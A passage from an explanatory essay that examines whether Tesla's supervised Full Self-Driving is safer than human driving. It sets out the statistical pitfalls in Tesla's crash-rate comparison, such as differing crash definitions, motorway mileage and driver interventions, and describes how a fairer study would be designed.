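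A lawyer quoted by Osmonbekov argues that the older people who would benefit most are often the least able to supervise. This is partly true, but age alone is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, though their experiments mostly measured responses to an alarm, and a driver supervising FSD may have to spot the problem unprompted. Osmonbekov cites University of Iowa research in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of poorer eyesight or slower reactions. NHTSA is investigating how FSD behaves at traffic signals.

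Tesla sold its system as "Full Self-Driving Capability" from 2016 and added "(Supervised)" to the name in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*. In June 2026 owners found that Tesla had added "supervised" to their old purchase agreements. Musk's "acid test" is whether a person can fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. He means a future version that needs no supervision, but some owners already treat the current version as if it needs none. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash.

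Instructions can establish who is responsible, but they seem to do much less to prepare drivers to intervene, since even trained drivers hit the obstacle in the Volvo experiments. A warning in a manual seems unlikely to outweigh months of smooth driving and an advertisement about freedom.

### The case that supervised driving is already safer

Tesla's answer is that results matter more than the design of the partnership. On its safety page, the company reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. If FSD really made major collisions eight times rarer, it would be hard to justify delaying it over an inadequate confidence display. The fleet also passed ten billion miles on FSD in May 2026, an impressive total. A person and a machine that make different mistakes could well be safer together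 than either is alone.

The comparison doesn't establish this. The Next Web points out that Tesla counts crashes differently from the NHTSA data it uses as a benchmark. If, for example, one side counted only crashes that set off airbags (18 per cent of police-recorded crashes, by NHTSA's figure) and the other counted every police-recorded crash, two equally safe groups would appear to differ by a factor of more than five. Tesla's benchmark may avoid this mistake, because it is also for "major" collisions, but the factor of eight means little unless the two methods match.

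Where people drive also affects their crash rate. In an invented example, drivers have one major crash per two million miles on motorways and one per 400,000 miles in town. The average driver covers 30 per cent of their miles on motorways and so crashes once in about 526,000 miles. If people use an automated system that has no effect on safety, and 90 per cent of the miles they drive with it are on motorways, they will crash once in 1.43 million miles, and the system will look nearly three times safer than the average driver. Owners may also switch it off in snow or heavy traffic, and they drive newer cars than the average American.

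The drivers' contribution is even harder to separate. According to The Next Web, documented drives on FSD average around 25 miles between interventions. At that rate, drivers would intervene about 212,000 times in the 5.3 million miles between major collisions. Most of those interventions would surely be matters of preference or navigation. But if just seven of them (one in 30,000) prevented a major collision, the software alone would have had eight major collisions in that distance, roughly as many as the average driver. If 70 did, it would have had nearly nine times as many as the average driver. Tesla's figure would be the same in both cases, so it can't show how much the result depends on drivers staying alert.

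Critics sometimes make the same kind of error in the other direction. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and The Next Web compares this with the figure of 5.3 million miles. But companies have to report even minor bumps by robotaxis, while the 5.3 million figure covers only major collisions. Comparisons with human drivers also depend heavily on the benchmark. The Next Web puts the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times the human average, and Osmonbekov puts it at about eight times.

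The makers' case has little independent support. The News International describes a Reuters investigation that found the evidence behind Tesla's European application weaker than the company claims. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. This lack of evidence doesn't show that partial automation is harmful, and most of the systems IIHS has studied do far less than FSD. TechSpot describes an Uber driver who uses FSD for about 95 per cent of his driving and whose score in Uber's app rose from 70 to 98 per cent. The app tracks things like braking and acceleration, so the higher score may reflect a smoother ride rather than fewer serious errors.

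A fairer study would compare the same drivers in the same cars on similar roads, with the system on for some journeys and off for others. It would count crashes in the seconds after a takeover as crashes with the system on. It would also need to run for months, because drivers' attention changes as they use the system.

Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions for version 15, but Nedelea notes that the company gives no baseline. If the rate fell from one in 100 miles to one in 2,500, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would still have about five critical errors to catch each year, which would provide occasional practice. If it fell from one in 10,000 miles to one in 250,000, the same driver would face one about every 20 years and would have to stay ready all that time. Part of any fall in interventions could also come from drivers paying less attention.
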